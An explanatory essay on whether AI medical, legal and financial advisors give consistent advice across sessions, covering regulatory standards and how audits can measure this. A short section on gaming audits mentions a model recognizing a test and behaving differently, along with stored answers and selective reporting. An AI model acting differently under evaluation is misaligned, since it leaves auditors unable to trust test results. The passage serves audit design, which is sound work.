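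Variation in advice can show which treatment works better, but accidental variation is an inefficient way to find out. Medicine already has randomized trials, in which patients agree to take part and researchers record the results. If an AI advisor recommends one drug on Monday and another on Tuesday and nobody follows up, patients bear the risk of an experiment and no one learns from it.

### The case for discretion

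Rules can't cover every case, so professionals need some freedom to depart from them. On the Kansas and Nebraska problem, GPT-5 followed the law every time, while about half of the judges departed from it. In a 2026 lecture on AI judges, Eric Posner suggested that GPT-5's perfect record might be a weakness. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he compared GPT-5 to law students, who also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

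Posner argued that judges' written opinions give only the "official story" of how they decide, leaving out the influence of experience and a sense of what society will accept. A model that learns from the opinions may learn only the official reasons. For a close call, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) similarly argues that the public will accept uniform AI output for routine legal work but not for decisions that depend on values.

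The objection is strongest where the law deliberately leaves the decision open. French judges who decide where a child will live after a separation may consider factors such as the child's wishes, but the law lists these only as a guide and doesn't set how much each one counts. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) trained programs to predict 18,937 of these rulings. Programs trained on a single judge's decisions scored up to 92.9% on a common measure of accuracy, while a program trained on many judges' decisions scored 82.6%, despite having at least 20 times as much data.

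Comparing the best single-judge programs with a general one exaggerates the gap, since a judge who nearly always rules for the mother is easy to predict. But Zambrano also found that programs trained on one judge didn't predict other judges well, which suggests that each judge has a stable approach. Defenders of discretion can say these judges are applying considered views about what children need, but the parents can reply that the result depends on which judge they get.

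Posner's argument also doesn't show that judges' departures from the rules are wise. In the war crimes appeal, sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges even though it was legally irrelevant. That might be mercy or the favoritism that the rules exist to prevent. To tell which, one would need to know whether the judges could defend their decisions openly and would extend the same sympathy to the next similar defendant.

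Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein take several versions of this objection seriously:

- **Dignity.** People don't want an organization to treat them as "cogs" in a machine, and they want someone to hear them out. The authors accept that this matters. But a judge can listen carefully to every defendant and still give similar sentences to similar ones, and it is hard to see how a lottery between harsh and lenient judges respects anyone's dignity.
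- **Rigidity.** A crude rule can produce worse decisions than the noise it removes. Their answer is to look for a better method. Guidelines can leave room for exceptions, and averaging independent judgments reduces noise without imposing any rule.
- **Changing values.** If judges must all follow today's values, the law may be slow to adopt better ones. The authors reply that institutions can revise their guidelines as values change.

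They conclude that these objections sometimes justify tolerating noise, but that reducing it is still worthwhile. Bayesian Investor Blog (2021) thought they were too polite to their critics, and expected the complaints about cost to look petty if anyone properly measured the cost of noise.

In a review for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling points out a tension that their replies don't fully resolve. The book recommends choosing open-minded people as judges but also binding them with tighter rules. Open-minded people may not want a job that lets them use that quality so little. The same problem could arise for doctors whose employers expect them to follow an AI advisor in nearly every case.

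### Which variation is worth keeping?

*Kahneman response* (Kahneman, 2022) applies the term noise to organizations whose members are supposed to speak with one voice. Two underwriters at one insurer fit this description because both set prices in the company's name, but two surgeons whom a patient consults separately do not. The patient went to the second surgeon for an independent judgment, and would lose most of the benefit if a hospital or a shared AI model made the two always agree.

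Variation is also worth keeping where people reasonably hold different values. One financial advisor may think a retired client should protect their savings, while another may think the client should be able to leave more to their children. If the advisors explain these priorities, the client can choose between them. An AI advisor could offer both approaches, as long as it labels them and gives the same recommendation to clients in the same position who choose the same approach.

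An advisor whose recommendations to a client conflict from one day to the next, though the facts are the same, is much harder to defend. Kling compares this to a baseball umpire who sees the same pitch twice and calls it a ball once and a strike once. Discretion can't justify the difference, because the umpire hasn't learned anything new or changed their view of the rules. A second session with the same AI model isn't an independent opinion either. A developer may still want a model to explore different lines of reasoning before it answers, but the client's treatment or savings shouldn't depend on which line it tries first.

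## What level of consistency should an AI advisor be held to?

AI advisors sometimes contradict themselves, so the people who build, buy and regulate them have to decide how much inconsistency to accept. They could require an AI advisor to be as consistent as human professionals, or to give the same recommendation whenever the important facts are the same. They could allow fewer contradictions as the stakes rise. Or they could have the advisor describe experts' disagreement the same way every time, without picking a side. A standard that works for a question with one right answer may work badly for a question that divides experts.

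### A drug dose and a blood thinner

As an example of a settled question, suppose a hospital gives a drug at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and a child weighs 20 kilograms. The dose is 300 milligrams, and advice to give any other dose is wrong.

One of Landon and colleagues' hospital cases illustrates a contested question. A 72-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat takes apixaban, a blood thinner that lowers her risk of a stroke. She comes to the hospital with a bleeding ulcer, and doctors seal the blood vessel. On the second day she feels better and is eager to go home. If she restarts the drug before she leaves, the ulcer may bleed again, but if she waits, she may have a stroke.

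Six AI systems answered this question five times each, and their published scores imply 17 answers for restarting and 13 for waiting. The systems that favored restarting stressed that the doctors had stopped the bleeding, while those that favored waiting stressed that the ulcer needed time to heal and suggested delays of 4 to 14 days.

The table shows what each standard would require in the two cases.

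| Standard | Drug dose | Blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| Match human professionals | No more contradictions than doctors or pharmacists make | No more reversals than doctors make |
| Same facts, same recommendation | 300 mg in every session | Always restart, or always wait |
| Stricter limit for higher stakes | Almost no reversals | Depends on how one measures the stakes |
| Same account of the disagreement | 300 mg, because experts agree | The same options and reasons in every session |

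### Matching human professionals

Prabhune and colleagues argue that we would doubt a professional who answered the same question differently on different days, and that language models must be as consistent as we expect that professional to be. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raises a related idea in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the consultancy Innolitics summarizes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA is considering comparing open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a "median clinician in practice". That comparison is about the quality of the answers, so using it as a standard of consistency is an inference.

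It makes sense to require an AI advisor to be at least as consistent as a human professional. A patient's alternative to an AI advisor is often a doctor, and if the AI contradicts itself no more than the doctor would, the patient is no worse off in that respect.

But professionals are less consistent than Prabhune and colleagues assume. The M-Path pathologists put a slide in the same class as before only 67% of the time, so an AI that repeated its diagnosis in two sessions out of three would match them. There seems to be no figure for how often one doctor would reverse the decision on the blood thinner. If doctors are evenly split, two of them will agree only half the time, and an AI advisor that chose at random would be just as consistent.

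Making an AI financial adviser match human advisers could make it less responsive to the client. *Same Person, Different Advice* cites research in which a language model's advice responded about three times as strongly to a client's stated risk tolerance as human advisers' did. An AI that copied the human advisers would give steadier recommendations, but partly because human advisers often give similar portfolios to different clients.

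### What a 2% reversal rate means

AI advisors can reasonably face a stricter standard than people because their developers can do more about inconsistency. Asking a model again is cheap. The clarifying-question experiment in *Same Person, Different Advice* used 29,750 requests and cost about $64, or a fifth of a cent per request. Real consultations are longer and cost more, but a company can still afford to ask a model the same question five times before answering a client, which a hospital can't do with a doctor.

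One AI model can also serve millions of people. If it departs from its usual recommendation in 2% of consultations, 20,000 out of every million people will get different advice by chance.

This doesn't make the AI riskier for any one patient. If 200 doctors each see 5,000 patients a year and depart from their usual advice 2% of the time, they too will give 20,000 patients unusual advice. But a developer who halves the model's reversal rate spares 10,000 people at once, while a hospital system would have to change the habits of 200 doctors to achieve the same.

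The 2% average can also hide a much higher reversal rate on close calls, which a standard that applies only to the average would miss. Suppose 95% of the million consultations are about settled questions, which the model always answers the same way, and 5% are about close calls, on which it gives one answer 60% of the time and the opposite answer 40% of the time. The overall reversal rate is still 2%, but the advice depends on chance for all 50,000 people with a close call, including the 30,000 who get the usual answer.

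### Asking until the answer suits

A client who wants a particular answer can keep opening new sessions until the AI gives it. The table shows how likely this is to work if the sessions are independent.

| Share of sessions that give the answer the client wants | Gets it within 5 tries | Gets it within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

People shop around among doctors too, but each appointment takes time and money, and a doctor who has already said no will usually remember. With an AI advisor, 20 tries might take ten minutes. A rate of inconsistency that is tolerable in a doctor may be too high for an AI, because a determined client can keep asking until they get an answer that is unlikely on any single try.

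Landon and colleagues recommend asking more than once, but this helps only if the person asking counts all the answers, because someone who stops at the first answer they like won't learn how unusual it was.

### The same facts, the same recommendation

According to Prabhune and colleagues, a model should give matching answers to requests that have the same meaning and the same material facts. It should personalize its advice only for explicit and legitimate reasons.

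They also call consistency a "legal imperative" and cite several lawsuits, including a Canadian case in which a tribunal held a company liable for a chatbot's false statement. Calling consistency a legal imperative overstates what this case shows, because the company's legal position would have been no better if the chatbot had been perfectly consistent and made the same false statement to every customer.

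This standard suits the drug dose. The nurse should get the answer 300 milligrams however she phrases the question, and 0.3 grams should count as the same answer because it leads to the same action.

Two systems met the standard on the blood thinner question but gave opposite advice. OpenEvidence recommended restarting the drug in all five sessions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended waiting in all five. A regulator who checked only for repetition would have passed OpenEvidence, even though it was the only system that didn't mention the patient's risk of a stroke, and it didn't discuss other steps such as a drug to reduce stomach acid.

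Perfect repetition is also hard to achieve, because making a model's calculations repeatable slows its server. A company might find it easier to meet the standard by storing answers and reusing them, which wouldn't help a patient who described the same problem in other words. The standard therefore has to cover reworded questions as well as exact repeats.

Another difficulty is deciding which facts are material. *Same Person, Different Advice* distinguishes between a client's willingness to take risk, which is for the client to state, and their capacity to take it, which depends on things like age and wealth. An advisor that treated only age and wealth as material would give very consistent advice, but it would override the wishes of a client who wanted no risk.

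### Stricter limits for higher stakes

Few people would mind if an AI advisor gave different answers at different times about which cream to use on an itchy rash. The FDA's discussion paper proposes a way to separate such cases from dangerous ones, which Innolitics describes as a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer.

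Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advice on adjusting insulin or on whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain ranks high. Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for doctors, since patients can't check the answer. A developer can't lower the ranking by adding "talk to your doctor".

A higher position on the grid means the developer must provide more evidence. The FDA doesn't propose using the grid to set a maximum rate of contradictions, so that step is an inference. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly argues that developers' duties under European law should depend on how severe and uncertain the risks are. The professions also offer some precedent, since US laboratories must score 100% on blood typing but only 80% on most other tests.

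To turn the idea into a number, a regulator could use a simple formula:

highest acceptable reversal rate = serious harms tolerated per consultation / chance that a reversal causes serious harm

Suppose the regulator will tolerate ten serious harms per million consultations. If one wrong dose in ten causes serious harm, the model can give a wrong dose in at most 100 consultations per million, or 0.01%. If only one reversal in 10,000 about the rash cream causes serious harm, the limit is 10%. These figures are invented, and it would be hard to measure how often an inconsistency causes serious harm, but the formula shows why a single limit for all advice makes little sense.

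The blood thinner case is harder. Experts may be divided because the two options are about equally good on average. If so, switching between them at random causes no extra harm overall, and the formula would allow the AI to do it, even though a stroke or a major bleed can be fatal, which seems to call for a very strict limit.

Irreversibility doesn't settle the matter either. The patient can stop or restart the drug tomorrow, but whether or not she takes it, she runs some risk of a stroke or a fatal bleed, and neither can be undone.

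A better objection to the coin toss is that two options can be equally good on average without being equally good for this patient. If she has watched a parent live with the effects of a stroke, she may accept a higher risk of bleeding to avoid one. An advisor that picks an option at random, or always picks the same one, gives her no chance to express that preference.

### Describing the disagreement

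An advisor could instead tell her that doctors disagree about when to restart the drug, and explain the reasons on each side. Landon and colleagues call for research on AI designs that show the model's uncertainty. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper classifies false confidence about contested information as a safety failure. Neither requires the advisor to describe the disagreement the same way every time, but that requirement follows if one also accepts that patients with the same facts should get the same advice.

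For the dose, the advisor should say 300 milligrams. Suggesting that experts disagree would be false and might lead a nurse to choose another amount. For the blood thinner, it should say in every session that some doctors would restart it before discharge because the bleeding has stopped and the risk of a stroke is high, and that others would wait for the ulcer to heal. It could then ask whether the patient worries more about a stroke or further bleeding, and base its recommendation on the answer.

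The main difficulty is deciding which questions are contested, and the advisor could be inconsistent about that too. If it describes the disagreement in 80% of sessions and just says "restart" in the rest, one patient in five won't learn that there was a choice. An advisor could also avoid contradicting itself by calling every question contested, which would make it useless. So the list of contested questions should come from guidelines or surveys of doctors, and testers should include settled questions to catch needless hedging.

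Some users will still want a verdict. A busy doctor, for example, may already know both sides and want to hear which is stronger. The advisor can give a verdict as long as it favors the same side each time and says that the call is close.

The most defensible standard combines these ideas, although none of these sources proposes doing so. On settled questions, an AI advisor should give the same correct recommendation whenever the material facts are the same, and the stakes should determine how much error is acceptable. On contested questions, it should give the same account of the options, and its recommendation should change only with the client's circumstances or priorities. In both cases, it should be at least as consistent as human professionals.

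### The EU AI Act

Current law is much less specific. *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act has the most direct wording on consistency. It requires developers to build high-risk AI systems that achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

Because of the words "in those respects", the article can be read as requiring steady performance overall, without guaranteeing that one patient will get the same advice twice. A system that is right about 90% of cases every month is consistently accurate, even if the patients who get wrong answers change from one session to the next.

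Another paragraph comes closer to covering cross-session consistency. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", and mentions backup systems as one way to achieve this. A regulator could argue that contradictory advice counts as an inconsistency, but the article doesn't define the term.

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold. Developers must state their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's introductory text, adds that the right level depends on the system's purpose and on the state of the art, so the requirement could become stricter as AI models improve.

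None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that delays in preparing technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Article 15 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing whether someone should get a loan, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

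Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An AI advisor might lose the exemption quickly if its developer regularly replaces the underlying model, depending on what counts as a significant change.

### US guidance on clinical software

In the United States, the FDA's rules depend on whether software counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains when software that advises health professionals falls outside the definition. It must meet four criteria:

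- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information about a patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation independently.

None of these criteria sets a figure for consistency, but the guidance distinguishes between questions with one acceptable answer and questions with several. To meet the third criterion, software normally has to offer options, such as a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat, rather than a specific instruction. If only one option is clinically appropriate, however, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends just that option, provided it meets the other criteria.

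By this logic, software could recommend only the 300-milligram dose, but for the blood thinner it should present both restarting and waiting as options. The guidance therefore gives developers some reason to show doctors that a question is contested. It doesn't require the software to list the same options in the same order when the doctor asks again.

The National Law Review points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, since a professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. But according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA hasn't said when a decision is time-critical.

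The law firm Covington also criticizes the guidance for not addressing AI or tools for consumers. The guidance does state that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and that the FDA's existing policies apply to it. Under some of those policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for certain kinds of software.

The August discussion paper deals with consistency more directly. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA's acknowledgment that methods for evaluating software with fixed outputs may not suit generative AI. Developers might have to test ten qualities, one of which is reliability, which includes consistency across repeated runs, rewordings, reordered information and long conversations. They would set their pass marks before testing.

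The paper could lead to the first US requirement to measure an AI medical advisor's consistency across sessions, but for now it isn't draft guidance. FDA says it proposes no policy changes. The comment period ended on October 19, 2026.

A weaker option is to warn users. According to RAPS, an FDA advisory committee said that users of generative AI should know that its output and reasoning may not be reproducible. A warning is honest and easy to give, but the patient with the ulcer still wouldn't know whether the answer she got would change.

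### Rules for financial advice

Financial regulators' guidance for robo-advisers, like the suitability rules for human advisers, focuses on the information that clients provide. According to *Same Person, Different Advice*, the guidance emphasizes questionnaire design. An AI advisor can follow a well-designed questionnaire and still recommend different portfolios to the same client in two sessions, and no current rule seems to require a company to measure this inconsistency.

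The paper's formula for discounting unreliable answers could provide a numerical standard. Under the formula, a one-level change in stated risk tolerance would shift the stock allocation recommended by the seven tested models by roughly 8 or 9 percentage points, instead of the 20 to 29 points it actually shifted. The researchers call this a standard of consistency, not of correct advice. A regulator would have to settle how reliable clients' answers are before writing such a figure into a rule.

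## How could a consistency standard be checked?

A tester can check an AI advisor's consistency with something much like the noise audits used on professionals, giving it the same cases in separate sessions and comparing its recommendations. The answers cost very little. The main audit in *Same Person, Different Advice* took 47,264 requests and cost about $98. Of that, $26 went on comparing the advice given to 800 households and $9 on testing three rewordings. Another $15 went on 7,182 requests that the researchers had to repeat because they had misread a data file, which made every client seem slightly more willing to take risks. These figures leave out the researchers' time, and longer conversations would cost more because each reply in the audit was a single number.

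### From choosing cases to running sessions

A regulator auditing an AI advisor that answers questions about medicines should take most of its cases from questions that real clients have asked, because invented ones can be unrepresentative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two popular sets of prompts for provoking harmful answers with 9,089 real user messages. On one measure of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.06 with the real messages. Prompts meant to provoke harm are expected to differ from ordinary ones, but a consistency audit whose questions differed this much from real ones would reveal little about the advice ordinary clients get.

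The regulator should also add extra borderline cases, because they produce most of the reversals, and report those results separately so that they don't inflate the overall disagreement rate. Suppose 5% of clients' questions are borderline, two sessions disagree on 48% of those, and the advisor never changes its answer to the rest. Two sessions will then disagree on 2.4% of questions in ordinary use, but on 24% in an audit where half the cases are borderline.

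Professionals then decide which facts in each case are material, before anyone sees the advisor's answers. Otherwise the company could excuse a reversal by claiming that a changed detail was important. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the first run.

The auditor writes several versions of each case. For the earlier example of a 20-kilogram child who needs 300 milligrams of a drug, the versions might be:

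- the same question word for word, to measure random variation
- the question in other words, or with an irrelevant detail such as the child's favorite sport, which shouldn't change the dose
- a vaguer answer from the parent, such as "about 20 kilos, I think", which should lead the advisor to ask for an exact weight
- a weight of 25 kilograms, which should change the dose to 375 milligrams.

Changing the weight catches an advisor that is consistent only because it ignores the client.

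The auditor should run the sessions through the website or app that clients use. A product may add its own instructions, search the web or reuse stored answers, so testing the underlying model alone can give different results. Landon and colleagues used public websites for their hospital cases. The financial researchers sent their requests through a service that passes them on to many AI companies, and did not record which company's servers answered. Their results therefore describe models rather than a product. The auditor should also shuffle the cases and spread the sessions over several days, so that an unannounced update doesn't affect only one group of cases.

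### How many sessions does each case need?

If an advisor gives one answer 90% of the time and the opposite answer 10% of the time, five sessions will all produce the same answer 59% of the time, and even 20 sessions will do so 12% of the time. The table shows how often a tester would see no disagreement.

| How often the advisor gives its less common answer | 3 sessions agree | 5 sessions agree | 20 sessions agree |
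|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 12% |
| 40% | 28% | 9% | under 0.1% |

A tester needs 29 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the advisor gives 10% of the time. Mitsuyama and colleagues ran each ethics case only three times, so even the models that never changed an answer in those runs may sometimes give a different one.

### How many cases does the audit need?

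The auditor can estimate how often clients in general get contradictory advice by putting each case to the advisor in just two sessions and counting the pairs that disagree. If the true rate of disagreement were 1%, 300 independent pairs would all agree only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). An auditor who finds no disagreements in 300 pairs can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. Kaur gives a shortcut called the "rule of three". If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the true rate is probably below 3/n. One disagreement in 300 pairs raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

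Stricter limits need far more cases. Suppose a regulator allows wrong doses in at most 0.01% of consultations. To show that an advisor meets this limit, the auditor would need about 30,000 consultations without a wrong dose. At the price the financial researchers paid, the requests would cost about $60, but someone would also have to write 30,000 different cases.

Repeating a few questions many times is no substitute for testing many different ones. Suppose again that 5% of questions are close calls and that the advisor is stable on all the others. An auditor who picks 30 questions at random has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of picking no close calls, in which case they will find no reversals no matter how often they repeat the questions. With 300 different questions, the chance of missing every close call is practically zero.

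Statisticians estimate how much information repetition adds with a formula called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of sessions per case, and ρ measures how similar the results of sessions on the same case are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values of 0.59 to 0.95 when models repeatedly attempted the same programming problems. With 30 cases and ten sessions each, those values give a design effect of 6.3 to 9.6, so the 300 sessions are worth only 31 to 48 independent ones (300 divided by the design effect). *GYROval* (2026) therefore recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then calculating the uncertainty from the differences between questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns of a similar problem when all the questions come from a few sources, for example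 if an auditor took every case from two hospitals.

Audit reports also need to state what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on an older model, Claude 2, in which four of 328 test prompts led to a harmful answer. The testers collected five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive one.

### Results by stakes and client group

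Averages can hide the most serious failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall score because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. An auditor should similarly score high-stakes advice, such as advice about insulin, separately from low-stakes advice, such as advice about rash cream.

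An audit should also report results separately for each group of clients, because the swings in one group can be much larger than the average, as they were for clients under 40 in the financial audit. Each group needs enough cases of its own. With two levels of stakes and six client groups, testing 300 pairs for each combination would take 7,200 requests and cost about $15 at the same price.

### Verdict, number, urgency and reasons

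Two answers can use different words and still lead the client to do the same thing, so the auditor should score the advice separately from its phrasing.

| Part of the advice | Counts as the same | Counts as different |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Restart the drug" and "Go back on it" | "Restart the drug" and "Wait" |
| Number | 300 milligrams and 0.3 grams | 300 and 375 milligrams |
| Urgency | "Go to the emergency room" and "Get emergency care now" | "See a doctor today" and "See a doctor this month" |
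| Reason for waiting | "The ulcer must heal" and "Your stomach needs time to recover" | "The ulcer must heal" and "Your risk of a stroke is low" |

A consistency standard should allow a margin for numerical answers, or trivial changes will count as reversals. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the model Jev answered 1,273 questions three times each. It chose the same answer every time on 98% of them, but gave exactly the same probability for its answer on only 45%. The average change was about 1.5 percentage points, which would rarely matter to a client.

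An advisor's reasons matter because clients may act on them later. A patient who is told that the ulcer must heal will probably ask about the blood thinner again in two weeks, but one who is told that the risk of a stroke is low may never ask.

A model's verdicts can be stable even if its reasons are not. In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), four models checked AI-written performance reviews and career statements against yes-or-no criteria and explained each verdict. The models checked each text 90 times at temperature 0, and their verdicts matched more than 99% of the time. To compare the explanations, Shergadwala extracted the main number, quotation or claim from each one, grouped those with nearly the same meaning, and calculated the share in the largest group.

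This share was about 19% when the models checked whether a performance review had at most 200 words. A model might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and answer yes both times. The share was above 90% when the models had to find specific items, such as examples of projects, and between 35% and 83% for criteria such as tone.

The 19% partly reflects a strict measure, since counts of 185 and 192 lead to the same verdict. But a model that can't count reliably may give the wrong verdict when a text has 199 words. Shergadwala recommends leaving such checks to ordinary code, and a company could do the same with dose calculations. The percentages come from older models judging workplace documents, so they may not apply to current AI advisors.

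Different models can also agree for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the models' reasons in seven ethics cases where all five had answered no, and found important differences in two. For longer explanations, *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes splitting each into claims and testing whether the claims support or contradict each other.

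A stable verdict may not depend on the evidence. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model that answers questions about medical images gave the same verdict across two runs on 57 of 60 questions when shown the real image, and on 55 of 60 when shown a blank one. Auditors should therefore include some cases that leave out the deciding fact, which a good advisor would ask for.

### Who scores the answers?

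People can't easily read tens of thousands of answers, so auditors often use another AI model to score them. But the scoring model can be inconsistent too. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models apply written rules to Korean customer support conversations three times. Each model's agreement with itself ranged from a kappa of 0.74 to 0.97. For the two older models in Yagubyan's study, a scorer needed an average of 11 repeats before its majority verdict was 95% likely to match its majority verdict from 50 repeats.

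Even a small scoring error rate can make a strict test unreliable. If the scorer misreads 2% of answers at random, two identical recommendations will appear to differ about 4% of the time. In 300 pairs this would create about 12 false reversals, so a perfectly consistent advisor would fail a 1% limit. People should read every pair that the scorer marks as a reversal, plus a sample of the others to look for reversals it missed.

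Human scoring also lacks a common method. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged AI answers about health. Most panels had five or fewer members. Researchers often wrote their own scoring rules, so two audits of "consistency" may measure different things.

### Retesting after an update

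*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long an audit's results remain valid. AI models read startup pitches that were identical except for the founder's gender, origin and university, and decided how much, if anything, to invest. The tests ran in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all. Only one of the four models from 2025 was still available through the same channel a year later. It had the same dated name, but the extra money it gave founders from elite universities had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000. Facchini could not determine why, partly because the 2025 responses did not record which model had answered.

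A dated name doesn't guarantee that a model will stay the same. OpenAI says it changes its server configuration a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output. Since October 8, 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog but not in the model's responses. Companies also sometimes give less warning than they promise. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of shutdown for models that should have had six under their policies.

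Facchini recommends a new audit whenever a provider announces a shutdown or a redirect, or when the recorded version changes. The auditor can run stored cases through the new version and compare its answers with the old ones. If two sessions with the old version disagreed on 2% of cases, and the new version disagrees with the old on 9%, the update has probably changed the advice on roughly 7%. The auditor should also count the answers that improved and those that got worse separately, because an update that corrects 12 answers and spoils 12 others changes the advice in 24 cases but leaves average accuracy the same.

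A company can detect unannounced changes to a model by monitoring it continuously. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token every hour and checks whether the model's probabilities for it have shifted. The researchers monitored 189 model services for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. The method costs about $0.14 a year per service, but it works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. It can't show whether the advice has changed, so it is best used to trigger a full retest.

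### Logs and live use

If a patient complains about last month's advice, the company should be able to show what its advisor said and try to reproduce it. It needs to log the whole conversation, the product's instructions to the model, any documents or memories the model used, the model version, the settings and the random seed. It should also record whether the answer was stored earlier or newly generated. If the provider has since withdrawn the model, the company can still use the log to prove what the patient was told, but nobody can find out how often the model would have given the same advice. These logs contain private medical and financial details, so the company also has to restrict who can read them.

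A company can check live use by rerunning a random sample of real questions in fresh sessions. If it reruns 1,000 questions a month and 2% of the new answers normally disagree with the originals, it should expect about 20 reversals a month. A jump to 40 would be very unlikely by chance. This works best for single questions, because in a longer conversation the client's next message depends on the advisor's last reply.

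### Passing the test without being consistent

A company that knows the test cases can store a good answer to each one. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently from usual. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test cases under controlled access. *Same Person, Different Advice* released its method rather than a fixed test set so that companies couldn't tune an advisor to pass it. Auditors should also replace cases after using them.

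A test is harder for an advisor to recognize when the testers pose as clients. Researchers have tested human financial advisors this way. With an AI advisor, testers could use ordinary accounts and describe their problems in everyday language. They might need a regulator's permission if the company's terms forbid false personal details.

An advisor can also avoid contradicting itself by giving vague advice that helps nobody, such as telling everyone to "ask a professional". Scoring accuracy and consistency together addresses this problem. For example, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures the share of tasks that a system gets right in every run. The table compares three invented advisors on yes-or-no questions with known answers.

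| Advisor | Average accuracy | Same answer in all 5 sessions | Right in all 5 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on every question | 90% | 59% | 59% |
| Always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Always says "ask a professional" | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Contested questions have no single right answer, so an auditor should check whether the advisor describes the main options and the reasons for each.

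Companies could also repeat a test and publish only the best result. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same videos in five identical runs. Its accuracy averaged 73%, but the best run was 7 percentage points above the worst. Auditors can prevent selective reporting by fixing the number of runs in advance and publishing every result.

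An advisor can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Facchini's test compared founders from elite universities with founders from other universities, before and after DeepSeek replaced its model. Among funded founders, the gap in amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the chance of getting any funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An advisor could similarly meet a limit on changed verdicts while becoming less consistent about urgency, so auditors need to measure both.

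### Who could run these audits?

The company that sells an AI advisor has the best access, because it can see the logs, its own instructions and live use, but it also has the strongest interest in passing the check. Outside researchers are more independent and can afford the test requests. The financial researchers checked the terms of the router and of each model's provider in October 2026 and found no ban on benchmarking. But outsiders can't inspect private logs, and *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model named in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its clients are using.

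A hospital that buys an AI advisor could ask for a contract that requires the vendor to provide logs and give notice of updates. None of the standard contracts that Facchini examined guarantees a stable model or notice of changes to it, though large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

Regulators could require independent audits. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission such audits for bias in the AI tools they use in hiring, and employers can rely on the result for up to a year. Facchini's findings suggest that a year is too long if the provider can change the model in the meantime. The EU AI Act requires companies that offer high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime, but Facchini reads it as setting no notice period for changes to the underlying model.

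Independent organizations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute already evaluate AI models, and a similar body could hold the secret cases for a consistency audit. It would also need the right to inspect a random sample of the company's logs, because auditors can't tell from undercover sessions alone whether the model generated an answer or the system retrieved a stored one.
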